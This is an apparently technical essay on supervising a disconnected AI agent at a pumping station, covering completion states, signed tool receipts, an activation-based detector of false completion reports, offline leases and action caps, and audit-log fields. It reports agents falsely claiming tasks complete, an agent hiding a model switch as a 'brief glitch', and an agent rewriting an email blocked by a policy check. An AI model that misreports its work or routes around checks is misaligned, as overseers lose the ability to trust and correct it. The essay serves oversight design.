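| State | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open | Possible in a partition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | The queue accepted the command | Whether anything will collect it | Yes |
| Sent | Software passed the command on toward the device | Whether the device received it | Yes |
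| Acknowledged | The device replied that it had received the command | Whether the device carried it out | Yes, if the agent can reach the device locally |
| Effect observed | A reading or image from after the command shows the intended change | Whether the reading is right and still holds | Yes, if there is a working sensor or camera on site |
| Confirmed centrally | The central system received the evidence and checked it | Whether anything has changed since | No |

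Valve 7 gets no further than "queued" because its controller is off. A valve with a working controller but a jammed stem would reach "acknowledged". The agent could honestly report most of the station's valves as "effect observed" before the link returns, provided they have position sensors. It cannot report any valve as "confirmed centrally" until then, so an order form that accepts only confirmed work would leave it with no truthful entry.

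Acknowledgement needs a precise definition because devices can reply at different points. In *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), simulated military devices acknowledge receiving a command and separately report completing the task. On real equipment, even a completion message may mean only that a motor ran for the expected time.

Checking an action's effect requires a further step. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) describes a robot system in which a model compares images taken just before and after an action and returns success, failure or ambiguity. When the task is to turn off a faucet, stopped flow supports reporting the task as complete, while continued flow leaves the task open and triggers another attempt. If the images are ambiguous, the system leaves the outcome unconfirmed. At a pumping station,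 stopped flow would be weaker evidence that a valve had closed, because a pump may have shut down upstream. A position sensor on the valve provides more direct evidence.

The five states describe only how far a command got. The form also needs entries for "not attempted", "failed" and "unknown", or an agent that skipped an order would have to choose a false entry. A summary of all 20 orders should count the orders in each state, so that nobody reads "18 commands sent" as "18 valves closed".

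### Whether the model or ordinary software sets the state

If the model chooses the state in a completion report, it can choose one that the evidence does not support. Ordinary software can instead set the state from tool receipts, which are the records it keeps of each tool call.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime carries out every call the model requests and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, the time and the duration. The runtime signs the receipt with a key the model cannot access, so the model cannot make a valid receipt for a call that never happened. If a report cites a receipt that doesn't exist, software can detect it immediately. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) creates its receipts outside the agent's own process and distinguishes a call that was invalid and never ran from one that ran and failed.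 A report about a valve can then state whether the command was never sent or was sent but did not succeed.

A receipt for the queue's "ok" would be genuine, however, so the software also needs rules about which receipts justify which state. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats permission to act, a successful tool reply and task completion as separate conditions. Before the agent reads any outside content, the system turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, required steps and observable conditions for completion. After each action, it checks that the tool and its inputs match what it authorized and that the conditions hold. It accepts a claim of completion only when it has verified every required step.

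Liao and colleagues tested the system on 1,349 cases in which an attacker tried to hijack a connected agent through the content it was reading, and no attack succeeded. These results do not show how many honest mistakes the completion checks would catch at a station.

*When May an Agent Stop?* describes a stricter check. Every required claim must cite a receipt that exists, belongs to the task, records a success and covers the right object and date. The software then repeats any calculation and compares the result with the agent's. The guarantee holds only if someone has listed the right requirements and the receipts accurately record what happened. If the requirement for valve 7 were only "a successful call to the valve tool", the order would pass even if the valve were open.

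Models can also fail to report completion. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that when the model had to write its own completion marker, 1.6% of runs ended because the marker was premature and 22.7% stopped because it was missing. At a station, a missing marker could make a finished order look unfinished and lead to an unnecessary trip by a technician.

The case for letting the model decide is strongest when a receipt can't show whether the task succeeded. In the station's two visual inspections, a receipt can show that the camera took a photograph at 11:15, but not that the pump casing has no crack. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers agents controlling computers and robots, notes that physical work often lacks an independent and fully observable signal of success. During a partition, a model will usually have to interpret the evidence.

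Written rules have gaps too, even in mathematics. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes proofs for a computer to check. Its software treats "the file compiles" and "the task succeeded" as different states. For proof tasks, it rejects any proof with a marker for unfinished work, but it does not reject a new axiom elsewhere in the file. An axiom is a statement that the proof assumes, so an agent might be able to assume the hard part. For tasks that create or modify a file, the software applies its rules first, then uses a language model to judge whether the result meets the goal.

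A pumping station could divide the work in a similar way. Software would set each order's state from receipts and sensor readings, and the model would write its own account in a separate field. The model could lower the state but never raise it. If a photograph showed water spraying from valve 7, the model could flag the order even though the position sensor read "closed". For an inspection, the software would record "photograph taken", and the form would label the finding as the model's judgment. None of these papers tests such a division on physical equipment.

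### Detecting false reports from a model's activations

Judges and text classifiers work from what an agent writes. Another option is to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find activation patterns associated with false completion reports.

The study covers 3,210 runs from three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some tasks were impossible ones taken from Guo and colleagues, and others were achievable. In 940 runs, the final report falsely stated or implied that the task was complete.

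At each step of a run, the system saves the activations from one layer of the model. It combines the activations from the first step, the average of those from the last few steps before the report, and the activations from the step that produces the report. A simple statistical formula turns the combination into a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score goes above 0.5 while the agent is working, the system interrupts the agent and tells it to check its evidence. The system makes a similar check before releasing the final report.

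The detector's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the model, while the best language-model judge reached 0.84. The detector caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 73% to 78% of the runs it flagged had false reports. False reports made up 29% of this dataset. At a station where 11% of reports were false, the same error rates would make about half of the flags wrong.

With neutral instructions, interrupting the agents cut the rate of false reports on impossible tasks from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Asking for honesty in the prompt, without the detector, lowered the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%. Using both lowered them to 9.8% and 14.0%. Xu, Song and colleagues ran the interruptions only on impossible tasks, so it is unclear how often an interruption would lead an agent to withdraw a true report.

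Calculating a score takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, not counting the time to copy the activations out of the model. In the tests, the interruptions also shortened the average run by 18% to 27%, because agents gave up on impossible tasks sooner.

The method needs access to the model's internals. An operator has that access with an open-weight model on a site computer, but usually not with a commercial cloud model. Each model also needs its own detector, so an agent that switches from a cloud model to a local one might have a detector for only part of its work.

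The detector is also weak on new kinds of task. When the training data for Qwen3-8B's detector left out web research, its AUROC on that work was 0.50, the same as guessing. It rose to 0.84 with four labeled examples of each outcome under each prompt. The detector also gave some wrong scores with high confidence. One agent had to find the last ingredient of a puzzle in a file that contained only random filler. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the risk score was 0.0004. In another run, the score stayed high through the final corrections, but the agent still reported success with a substitute document. A station using this method should send the score with the report, because the agent may not correct itself.

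This kind of detector also has no information about the equipment. If a valve jams but the tool returns "ok", and nothing else in the agent's context suggests trouble, the activations are unlikely to reveal that the report is false.

### What offline checks did and cost on a Raspberry Pi

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured several checks on a Raspberry Pi 5 with no network access. Their system answered questions from stored documents and did not operate equipment. They work for a company that sells related software, but the experiment used open-source tools and they released the code and data.

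One classification sorts deployments into five levels, from C0, with a permanent cloud connection, to C4, with no physical connection to outside networks. The pumping station would be at C2, which covers systems that run fully offline and synchronize from time to time.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 questions. A third had answers in the 950 stored passages. Another third had no answer there, although the passages covered their topics. The rest were on topics the passages did not cover. The table gives the results for all three models with three passages in the prompt.

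| Check | What it did | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the model to decline if the passages hold no answer | Models declined 91–99% of questions on missing topics, but only 47–71% of unanswerable questions on covered topics | No extra step |
| Software treats a reply with no answer text as declining | The share of answers that were wrong fell from 81% to 46% for the smallest model and from 36% to 29% for the largest | Negligible time and no correct answers lost |
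| Software blocks a question if no passage matches it well | Models declined 3–7 points more of the unanswerable questions on covered topics | 3–8 points of correct answers |
| A second small model checks whether a passage supports the answer | Models declined up to 5 points more of those questions | 4–7 points of correct answers and over 2 seconds per answer |
| Software checks the signature and hashes on a document update | It rejected 3 of 9 bad updates | 4.5 milliseconds |
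| Software also checks version, expiry, withdrawn keys and compatibility | It rejected all 9 | About the same |

Testing whether a reply contained an answer at all was the easiest check to run and one of the most useful, because the smallest model gave a citation but no answer for 30% of all questions. The equivalent in a completion report would be an order marked "effect observed" with no reading attached, which software could easily reject.

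Checking that the evidence exists was much weaker. When the largest model answered unanswerable questions on covered topics, 96% of its answers matched words in the stored passages, even though those words did not answer the question. A report on valve 7 that cited the gauge on valve 8 would pass the same kind of check, so the software must also compare the valve numbers.

The researchers also tested an update that contained 150 false passages and had a valid signature from the authorized publisher. It passed every update check. Afterward, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered none of 30 questions it had answered correctly before. It gave the planted answer to 14 of them, and 13 of those answers also passed the remaining checks. As Feretzakis and Papaspyridis acknowledge, none of the mechanisms they evaluated establishes that the evidence is true. A faulty position sensor at the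 station would cause the same problem by supplying false evidence.

The largest model took a median of 50 seconds to answer a question, and the middle one took 22 seconds. If reviewing a report took as long as answering a question, the largest model could review all 20 reports in about 17 minutes, well within a six-hour outage.

### When an observation stops counting

A completion report should include the time of the observation and an expiry time, after which the observation no longer counts as evidence of the present state. Suppose valve 7's controller recovers, and the position sensor reads "closed" at 12:10. When the report arrives at 16:00, it supports the claim that the valve was closed at 12:10. How long the reading should count as evidence of the present state depends on who or what else can move the valve. The limit might be an hour if technicians are working at the site, or several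 weeks if the valve is padlocked. After that, the reported status should change from "effect observed" to "last observed closed at 12:10", which remains true.

The agent's inputs also need age limits. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, out-of-date data led to dishonest responses 18.6% of the time. Software at the station could check each reading's age against its limit and return an explicit error to the model if the reading has expired.

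All of this depends on the site computer's clock, which may drift or reset during a long outage. The expiry check on the Raspberry Pi had the same weakness. Numbering the updates lets a device refuse an older one without a clock, but the device can't tell whether somebody is holding back newer ones. Sequence numbers on reports would show which report came first, but not how long ago each was written.

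*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for what the central server should display while an agent is out of contact. The protocol is a draft that no standards body has adopted. Each agent sends the server a signal, called a heartbeat, at least every five minutes. If the server receives no heartbeat for two and a half times the agent's chosen interval, it marks the agent "unreachable". The pumping station would show as unreachable within 12.5 minutes of losing its link. The server continues to display the last known state of each task but labels it stale. Agents can store their status messages during brief outages and send them together afterward.

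Under the draft, the server can reject a true report after a long partition. An agent may declare a maximum duration when it starts a task, and the server may mark the task "timed out" if it receives no further update by then. That state is final, so the server rejects later changes to it. Suppose an agent started an order to close a valve at 10:00, just before the link failed, with a two-hour limit, and closed the valve at 10:20. The server could time out the order at noon and then reject the agent's true report at 16:00. A central system that expects partitions needs separate states for "no report by the deadline" and "not done by the deadline".

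## Limiting what the agent may do while disconnected

The central office can learn exactly what the pumping station's agent did from a careful report, but only afterward. If the agent sends water down the wrong pipe at 11:00, an accurate report at 16:00 comes too late to prevent it. To prevent this kind of harm, the office has to decide before the link fails which actions the agent may take alone, how many, and for how long.

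### How quickly an agent acts and how long supervision disappears

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, measured both on a home-automation system. Three agents ran on a desktop computer, an Android phone and a mini PC, and controlled devices such as lights and switches. With everything connected, the time from an agent's command to confirmation that the device had changed state averaged 116.7 milliseconds, and 95% of the 150 commands timed took less than 152 milliseconds. A motorized valve takes a second or two to move, so the researchers conclude that a monitor could notice a wrong command before the valve finished moving. However, they timed a light and did not build anything to intercept commands.

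They then switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, which forced it to reconnect through a USB link. The phone was out of contact for 35.7 seconds, during which nobody could send its agent a command or see its logs. Network recovery took 33.6 of those seconds. The messaging layer, tested alone, reconnected in 9.3 milliseconds on average, so faster messaging software would barely shorten the outage.

The testbed was small and ran much of its inference in the cloud, so the researchers could measure how long supervision was missing but not what a self-sufficient agent would do during that time. The USB link was a developer's debugging tool, and they expect a switch to a mobile network to be quicker. The pumping station's six-hour outage is about 600 times as long as the one they measured. Their messaging system also accepted unauthenticated messages, which would be a serious weakness in a system that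 sends permissions to a remote site.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents defer safety-critical actions when the network is unstable. Ordinary software at the station should detect the lost connection and apply the offline limits, because an operator shouldn't rely on the model to do so. When the researchers gave the phone's agent more data than its local model could handle, the software switched to a cloud model without notifying anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch".

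### Denying every action without a live decision

The strictest policy is to block every action until the agent receives permission for it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and software converts it to a standard form. A program called the governor then compares the action with the operator's rules and the state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny. A tool runs only if it receives a permit for that exact action. If the governor crashes or the agent can't reach it, the action waits or fails. In tests on a single workstation, all 200 simulated timeouts and emergency stops ended in denial or deferral.

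The best argument for this policy is that a disconnected agent may be following orders or rules that the office has since changed. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, argues that in safety-critical regulated settings, halting an agent is always better than letting it act on outdated or unverified rules. Sharma's main example is an agent that recommends drug doses for children with cancer, where the system verifies its rules every 60 seconds and halts if it cannot. Under that rule, the pumping station's agent would stop by 10:01 and do nothing until 16:00.

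An operator could keep the agent working by putting the governor on the site computer. But Fatmi requires every copy of an operator's rules to agree, and the station's copy cannot receive changes during a partition. A local governor would enforce the rules as they stood at 10:00, which may be reasonable, but it could not check them against the operator's current rules.

### Continuing work but withholding the results

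Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a compromise for a system where agents with different owners trade services and record their work on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. If the server that orders the ledger's entries goes down, the system enters a "degraded mode" in which agents continue their existing tasks while the system stores their outputs and queues the ledger entries in order. It releases nothing to the customer until the ledger is working again and the usual checks have passed. If the outage lasts longer than 30 minutes, all work halts by default, and a person must review it before it resumes.

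This policy saves time without letting anyone act on unchecked results. The 30-minute limit, which operators can change, keeps the backlog small enough for people to review. Ruan and Zhang had planned but not yet run their tests of degraded mode. Their design also covers ledger outages, when people may still be able to reach the agents by other means.

The policy suits work that produces information. The station's agent could photograph the pumps, draft its two inspection reports and hold them until the office has looked at the photographs. It can't hold back the result of closing a valve, because that takes effect immediately. For the 18 valve operations, it could only prepare, for example by reading the gauges and working out a safe sequence, and then wait. Any order that depends on an earlier valve operation would also have to wait.

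### Continuing within offline limits

Under the most permissive of the three policies, the agent keeps acting within limits set in advance. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a shop's inventory agent that loses access to its central database. It keeps serving orders from a stored copy under a "caution policy", because turning away every customer would cost more than an occasional mistake. The design aims for an effect of less than 1% on the share of visitors who buy, but this figure is not a measured result.

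An operator can send the limits with the task. *Execution Contract Pattern*, a design page for the robot-fleet platform FlexGalaxy.AI, describes a package that a robot receives while still connected. The package contains the task, the permitted actions, the necessary map data, constraints such as a minimum battery level and a deadline, and instructions for what to do if the task fails. The platform confirms that the robot has the package before the link can drop. For valve 7, the package might permit one close command and one retry, forbid any other valve movement, and include an instruction to leave the valve alone if both attempts fail.

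Limits are harder to enforce when several agents share them, because a disconnected agent can't tell how much the others have used. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that a disconnected agent can spend from a shared budget without risking an overspend only if the center has given it its own share beforehand and subtracted that share from what the others can use.

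For example, a water company that will tolerate 60 unsupervised actions across three stations could give each station 20. Each station could then act without contacting the others, but if one needed only five actions, the others couldn't use its remaining 15 until the stations reconnected.

Uncertain actions also need to count against the limit. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, split between workers A and B:

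1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. A's controller times out, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's unused payment to the budget.
4. B receives that payment and spends it.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have made three payments from a budget of two, although each step looked reasonable at the time. Zhu and Wang propose deducting each action from the budget before the agent sends it, and restoring the credit only on reliable evidence that the action did not happen and can no longer happen. If the station's agent sends a close command and gets no reply, that command still counts toward the limit of 20.

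The researchers checked the method with formal models and with two processes that they deliberately crashed at awkward moments, and it never exceeded the budget. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. It limits how much the agent does but doesn't ensure that its actions are correct.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Sharma's argument for halting assumes that a halted agent leaves things in a safe state. If an agent stops recommending drug doses, a doctor can still choose the dose. At an unstaffed pumping station, an agent might open an inlet to fill a tank and halt before closing it, and the tank could overflow. An agent that halts before starting a standby pump could leave a district without water. The station's logic controllers would prevent some of these outcomes, but only those their designers had anticipated.

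Fatmi deliberately leaves task completion out of the evaluation of *Faramesh*, so its 200 correct refusals don't show how much harm refusing would do. An operator has to estimate that harm for each task by considering what state the site would be in if the agent did nothing more for six hours.

A cap can also be dangerous if it stops the agent partway through an operation. Suppose the agent has used 18 of its 20 actions and starts a four-step operation that closes one supply line and opens another. It would reach the cap after the second step, perhaps with both lines closed. The software should therefore let the agent start an operation only if enough actions remain to finish it, and should reserve those actions before the first step.

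The package also needs a fallback instruction that works without a connection. *Execution Contract Pattern* lists five responses to failure: retry, reassign the task to another device, call an operator, hold, or abort. A disconnected agent can't call the central office or pass the task to a distant device, so it can only retry, hold or abort. If a task fails when a tank is half full, "hold" would have to mean "close the inlet and keep watching the level", because stopping all activity would leave the inlet open and let the tank overflow.

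### Permissions that expire

The office can limit how long an agent acts alone by issuing a *lease*, a permission that expires unless the issuer renews it. Suppose the office gives the station's agent a two-hour lease on valve operations and renews it every few minutes while the link is up. If the last renewal arrives just before the link fails at 10:00, the agent may operate valves until noon. After that, the software rejects its valve commands without anyone having to reach the station.

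The office can't withdraw the permission before noon. If someone discovers at 10:30 that the orders are wrong, the office can mark the lease as revoked in its own system, but the station can't learn of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation a largely unsolved problem for permissions that work offline, especially when an agent has passed its permission on to others. A site that can verify a permission without contacting the issuer can also accept one that the issuer has withdrawn. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) treats this as a basic trade-off. A service that reports whether a permission is still valid makes revocation easier, but a disconnected site can't consult it.

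Revoking an agent's permission does not always stop its actions, even with a working link. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's permission was revoked after it had requested to read a file but before the read finished. The read continued under the old permission, and the revocation affected only the later write. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) scheduled an action and then tried to stop it. The action still took place in two runs where they only canceled the task and in one where they only withdrew the permission at its source. They stopped it in two other runs by also making the component that would carry out the action reject the old permission.

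At the pumping station, the valve controllers, or a gateway in front of them, must check the lease at the moment of action. Suppose the agent queued valve 7's close command at 10:40, when its lease was valid. If the valve's controller regains power at 12:10 and runs the command without checking the lease, the valve will close ten minutes after the lease expired. Fatmi's permits have a validity period for this reason. A tool that receives a permit too late must ask for a new decision, and if it can't do so because of a partition, it must not move the valve.

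Leases depend on clocks. If the station's clock runs slow, the agent keeps its permission for too long, and if it runs fast, the agent stops early. Ordinary drift matters little, since even a clock that loses 100 parts per million, which is poor for a computer, would extend a two-hour lease by less than a second. A restart can cause a much larger error. Suppose the site computer restarts at 11:30 and its clock comes back reading 10:05. A lease due to end at 12:00 would then run until 13:25. The safe response is to cancel the lease after any restart, even though a brief power cut would then stop the agent's work.

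Slow delivery can also extend a lease if the station starts counting when a renewal arrives. The station should instead count from when it requested the renewal. The office counts from when it granted the request, which is always later, so the station's lease ends first if both clocks run at the same rate. The office should still add a margin for clock error before it treats the lease as over.

Until then, the office doesn't know whether the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang recommend reporting such cases as "indeterminate", so that nobody mistakes a timeout or a lost connection for a successful shutdown.

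### Counting the unchecked actions

The number of actions an agent can take during a gap in supervision is its rate of action multiplied by the length of the gap. Sharma uses this formula to calculate that 5,000 medical agents, each making 100 recommendations an hour, would make 168 million recommendations during a 14-day delay in updating their rules. Sharma calls these actions "unsafe", but the formula counts all unchecked actions. Many of them might be the same under the new rules, so the number of wrong ones could be far smaller.

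Suppose the station's agent takes 12 actions an hour, counting every command, reading and photograph. In six hours, it takes 72 unchecked actions, an average of 3.6 for each of its 20 work orders. A cap of 20 actions would stop it after 100 minutes, at 11:40. The table compares this cap with the other limits, assuming the same steady rate.

| Limit | When the agent stops | Unchecked actions |
|---|---|---|
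| Sharma's 60-second halt | 10:01 | 0 or 1 |
| Ruan and Zhang's 30-minute halt | 10:30 | 6 |
| Cap of 20 actions | 11:40 | 20 |
| Two-hour lease | 12:00 | 24 |
| No limit | It doesn't stop | 72 |

When the agent works at a steady rate, the cap and the lease give similar results, but they protect against different faults. If a software fault made the agent repeat a command every five seconds, it could send 1,440 commands during a two-hour lease, whereas the cap would stop it after 100 seconds. If the agent worked very slowly, it might not reach the cap all day and could be acting on orders the office had canceled hours before. An operator can use both and stop the agent at whichever limit it reaches first.

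The cap's effect depends on what it counts. If it counts all actions, the agent will stop after finishing only about five of its 20 orders. If it counts only commands that move a valve, the agent can finish all 18 valve orders without reaching the cap, provided each order needs only one such command. Counting readings makes little sense because it discourages the agent from checking its work.

A single count also gives a small adjustment and a major shutdown the same weight. Zhu and Wang's budgets can set separate limits on money, number of actions and units of risk, and an agent can't convert one into another without separate authorization. For example, the station could allow 20 valve commands, but only two on the main supply line.

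### How payment cards work offline

Chip cards have used offline limits of this kind for decades. A payment terminal may have no connection, for example on an aircraft, so the bank has to decide in advance how much the card may spend there. EMV, the international standard for chip cards, sets limits in both the card and the terminal.

The card's chip counts transactions and can store the count from the last time the card was in contact with the bank. The difference is the number of transactions since then. The bank can set two limits on this number. Above the lower limit, the terminal should contact the bank if it can. Above the upper limit, a terminal that can't reach the bank should decline the payment. Many cards also limit the total amount spent offline.

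The terminal has its own limit, called a floor limit, and payments above it need the bank's approval. A terminal that can connect also sends some randomly chosen smaller payments for approval, so a thief can't be sure of avoiding a check by keeping payments small.

When the card approves a payment offline, the chip uses a secret key to compute a code from the transaction details, including the amount and the counter. The terminal stores the code and later sends it to the bank, which can verify that the genuine card approved that amount. A gap in the counter values shows that the card started a transaction the bank has no record of, although the customer may have abandoned it.

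Parts of this design would carry over to the pumping station. The customer can't reset the counter, because it is inside a chip the bank issued. Similarly, the agent's cap should be in a component the agent can't rewrite, such as the gateway to the valve controllers. The upper and lower limits would also be useful if the link is weak rather than dead. After 10 actions, the agent might have to try to reach the office before each new one, and after 20 it would have to stop.

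The comparison with payment cards is weaker for losses. A bank can set its offline limits by how much money it is willing to lose, and it can refund a customer after fraud. The pumping station's losses could include a flooded basement or a day without water, which are harder to price and may be impossible to reverse. The code also proves only that the card approved a payment, not that the shop delivered the goods, just as a signed record of a valve command doesn't prove that the valve moved.

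### Sorting actions by what can be undone and what can be seen

Some actions can do much more harm than others, so an operator needs to decide which ones the agent may take offline. That decision should depend mostly on whether someone can easily reverse the action and whether the site has effect evidence, such as a sensor reading, to show what happened. The table gives one possible set of rules for the station.

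| Action | Effect evidence | No effect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Closing a bypass valve that has a position sensor: allow, up to the cap | Closing a similar valve without a sensor: allow a few, but start nothing that depends on it |
| Hard to reverse | Draining a tank that has a level gauge: allow only if the office approved it in advance or waiting is more dangerous | Adding a chemical without a flow meter: hold until the link returns |

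Effect evidence makes a reversible action much safer, because the agent or a controller can see the error and reverse the action during the outage. It helps less with an irreversible action. If the agent drains the wrong tank, a level gauge can show the mistake and may help to stop the draining early, but it can't restore what has already drained. In their work on budgets, Zhu and Wang similarly say that compensating afterward for an irreversible payment, message or physical action is weaker protection than preventing it.

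The two visual inspections don't fit in the table and need no cap, because they change nothing at the station.

Some actions can be undone without harm only for a while. A closed valve can be reopened, but if it supplies a hospital, harm begins when the hospital's own tank runs dry. An action that the office would normally notice and reverse within five minutes could stand for almost six hours during the outage. The operator should therefore judge whether an action can be undone in time by assuming the longest disconnection it expects.

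Actions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. For example, closing either of a pump's two inlets may be safe, but closing both could damage the pump. A list of permitted actions would miss this. A governor like Fatmi's, which compares each proposed action with the system's current state, could catch it if someone had written the right rule and the station's sensors supplied the state.

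The operator should do this sorting before the outage and store the result outside the model. An agent that classified its own actions could label a hard-to-reverse action as minor when under pressure to finish its list.

### Reassigning a silent agent's tasks or holding them

The office also has to decide what to do about the orders it can no longer track. It can assume that the agent has stopped and give the work to someone else, or it can hold the orders until the link returns. Reassigning the work could lead two parties to carry out the same order, while holding it could leave urgent work undone for hours if the agent's computer failed along with the link.

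*Edge-Cloud Reconciliation Pattern*, another of FlexGalaxy.AI's design pages, describes how the platform locks a robot's tasks when it loses contact with that robot and replans only for the robots it can still reach. The platform estimates the missing robot's progress from the task, the elapsed time and the expected battery use. The page describes the lock as a deliberate choice, based on the judgment that a delayed task is less harmful than two robots carrying out conflicting work. It also warns that the estimates get worse over time, particularly in a busy warehouse. It reports no test results.

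That judgment is plausible for warehouse robots, which can usually pick an item an hour late. It is less convincing for a valve that must close before a tank overflows. The harm from a duplicate also varies. Closing a closed valve does nothing, but adding a second dose of chlorine could make the water unsafe. Undoing duplicated work can also be expensive or impossible. The office could reassign an urgent order that is harmless to repeat and hold one that is dangerous to repeat, unless the delay would be worse than the duplicate.

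A lease makes reassignment safer. If the agent's lease expires at noon and every valve controller enforces it, the office can add a few minutes for clock error and then send a technician without hearing from the agent. The technician could start work almost four hours before the link returns. If the office instead reassigned the orders at 10:30, the agent could still open a valve while the technician was working on the pipe, so the technician would need a switch at the site to disconnect the agent from the equipment. The haul truck at Goonyella Riverside, which began moving while the excavator operator was on foot, shows what can happen when a person expects to be in control but the machine can still act on its own.

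An expired lease only stops new actions. As Zhu and Wang point out, it doesn't cancel a command the agent has already sent, so it isn't evidence that the agent left the work undone. The technician should therefore inspect each valve before touching it and tell the office what position it was in.

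## Deciding what is recorded, and by whom

A technician who inspects valve 7 and reports that it was open gives the office an account that the agent did not write. But for most of the six-hour outage, the office has only what the station's computers recorded at the time, and nobody can fill in a missing detail afterward. The operator therefore has to decide before the link fails which details go into each entry and which component writes them.

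### The fields in an entry

The *local record* is the log of decisions and actions that the station keeps during a partition. The office will want to check that log against its rules as well as the state of the valves. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how a missing field can defeat such a check. Checking a log against a rule like "this tool needs prior approval" can show that the agent complied, show that it didn't, or settle nothing. If no relevant entry contains a field that the rule needs, the rule is *undecidable*, however many events the log contains.

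For example, valve 7 might close on a queued command ten minutes after the agent's lease expired. A checker can see that the valve moved too late if the log entry includes the lease's expiry time, but can't tell whether it should have moved at all if the entry leaves out the permission.

An operator can therefore start with the questions a checker will ask, then choose the fields needed to answer them. The table shows this for the valve 7 order.

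| Field | Example | What a checker can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Task and its version | Order 7, version 2 | Whether the agent followed the current order or one the office had replaced |
| Policy version | Offline limits, version 9 | Which rules the station was enforcing |
| Model and software versions | Local model 3.1, valve tool 1.4 | Whether an update or a switch to a smaller model came just before the error |
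| Inputs and their age | Upstream pressure 3.1 bar, read 40 seconds earlier | Whether the agent acted on out-of-date information |
| Tool and exact arguments | Close command, valve 7, full travel | Whether the agent chose the right valve |
| Permission relied on | Lease until 12:00, command 9 of 20 | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
| Result | "Queued" | How far the command got |
| Effect evidence | None at 10:40, "closed" at 12:10 | Whether the valve moved, and when |
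| Sequence number | 412 | Whether entries are missing or out of order |
| Time and its source | 10:40:12, site clock, last set at 09:58 | How far to trust the time |
| Link state | Down since 10:00 | Whether the agent could have asked the office |

The log needs to include the full arguments of each action. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. A receipt that contains only a hash of the arguments has a similar weakness. Someone who has the original command can confirm that it matches, but nobody can work out from the hash alone which valve the agent named.

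The nearest thing to an agreed minimum is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission, in a framework known as AIMS. The July 2026 text, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires tamper-evident audit records with at least these items:

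- the agent's verified identifier
- the person or system it is acting for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on whether to permit it
- the time, and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission or other corrective step, and its cause

A log could meet this minimum and still not show whether valve 7 closed. The list covers who asked to do what and who permitted it, but leaves out the result, the evidence of its effect, the age of the inputs, the source of the time and the state of the link. It also includes some items missing from the table above, which the station should add. The agent's identifier matters if two agents share a site, and an entry for each expired or withdrawn lease would show when the agent should have stopped.

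AIMS is not yet a standard, but an IETF working group has adopted the draft and is continuing it under a new name. In April 2026, before the adoption, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rated it only a partial answer and noted that its security sections were unfinished. The July draft's security section mostly refers readers to other specifications.

### Refusals, retries and restarts

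A log of successful commands can mislead even if every entry is complete. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but leaves out that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the rules.

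At the pumping station, the equivalent events include commands that the gateway refused, second attempts, restarts of the site computer, switches between models, and link failures and recoveries. Each needs its own entry. The start and end of every order also need entries, because missing inspection entries could mean either that the agent skipped the inspection or that the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase as a possible solution, although they regard the problem as open.

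The runtime should write one log entry before it sends a command and another when the result arrives. If the computer crashes between the two, the log will still show that the agent may have acted, for example by moving a valve. If the runtime logged only results, there would be no record of that command.

This much recording should not slow the station down. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a motorized valve takes to move.

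### Why the model's reasoning is not evidence of what it did

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a runtime can save this text. The reasoning for an order might read, "I will close valve 7 and check that the pressure falls. The pressure has fallen, so the valve is closed." The model could produce this text even if no command was sent and no pressure reading was received, although it looks like a detailed first-hand account.

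Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Hearsay*, a study of whether outsiders can check agents' records, that "a witness to the saying is not a witness to the said". A saved line of reasoning about a valve establishes that the model wrote the line, but not that the line is true.

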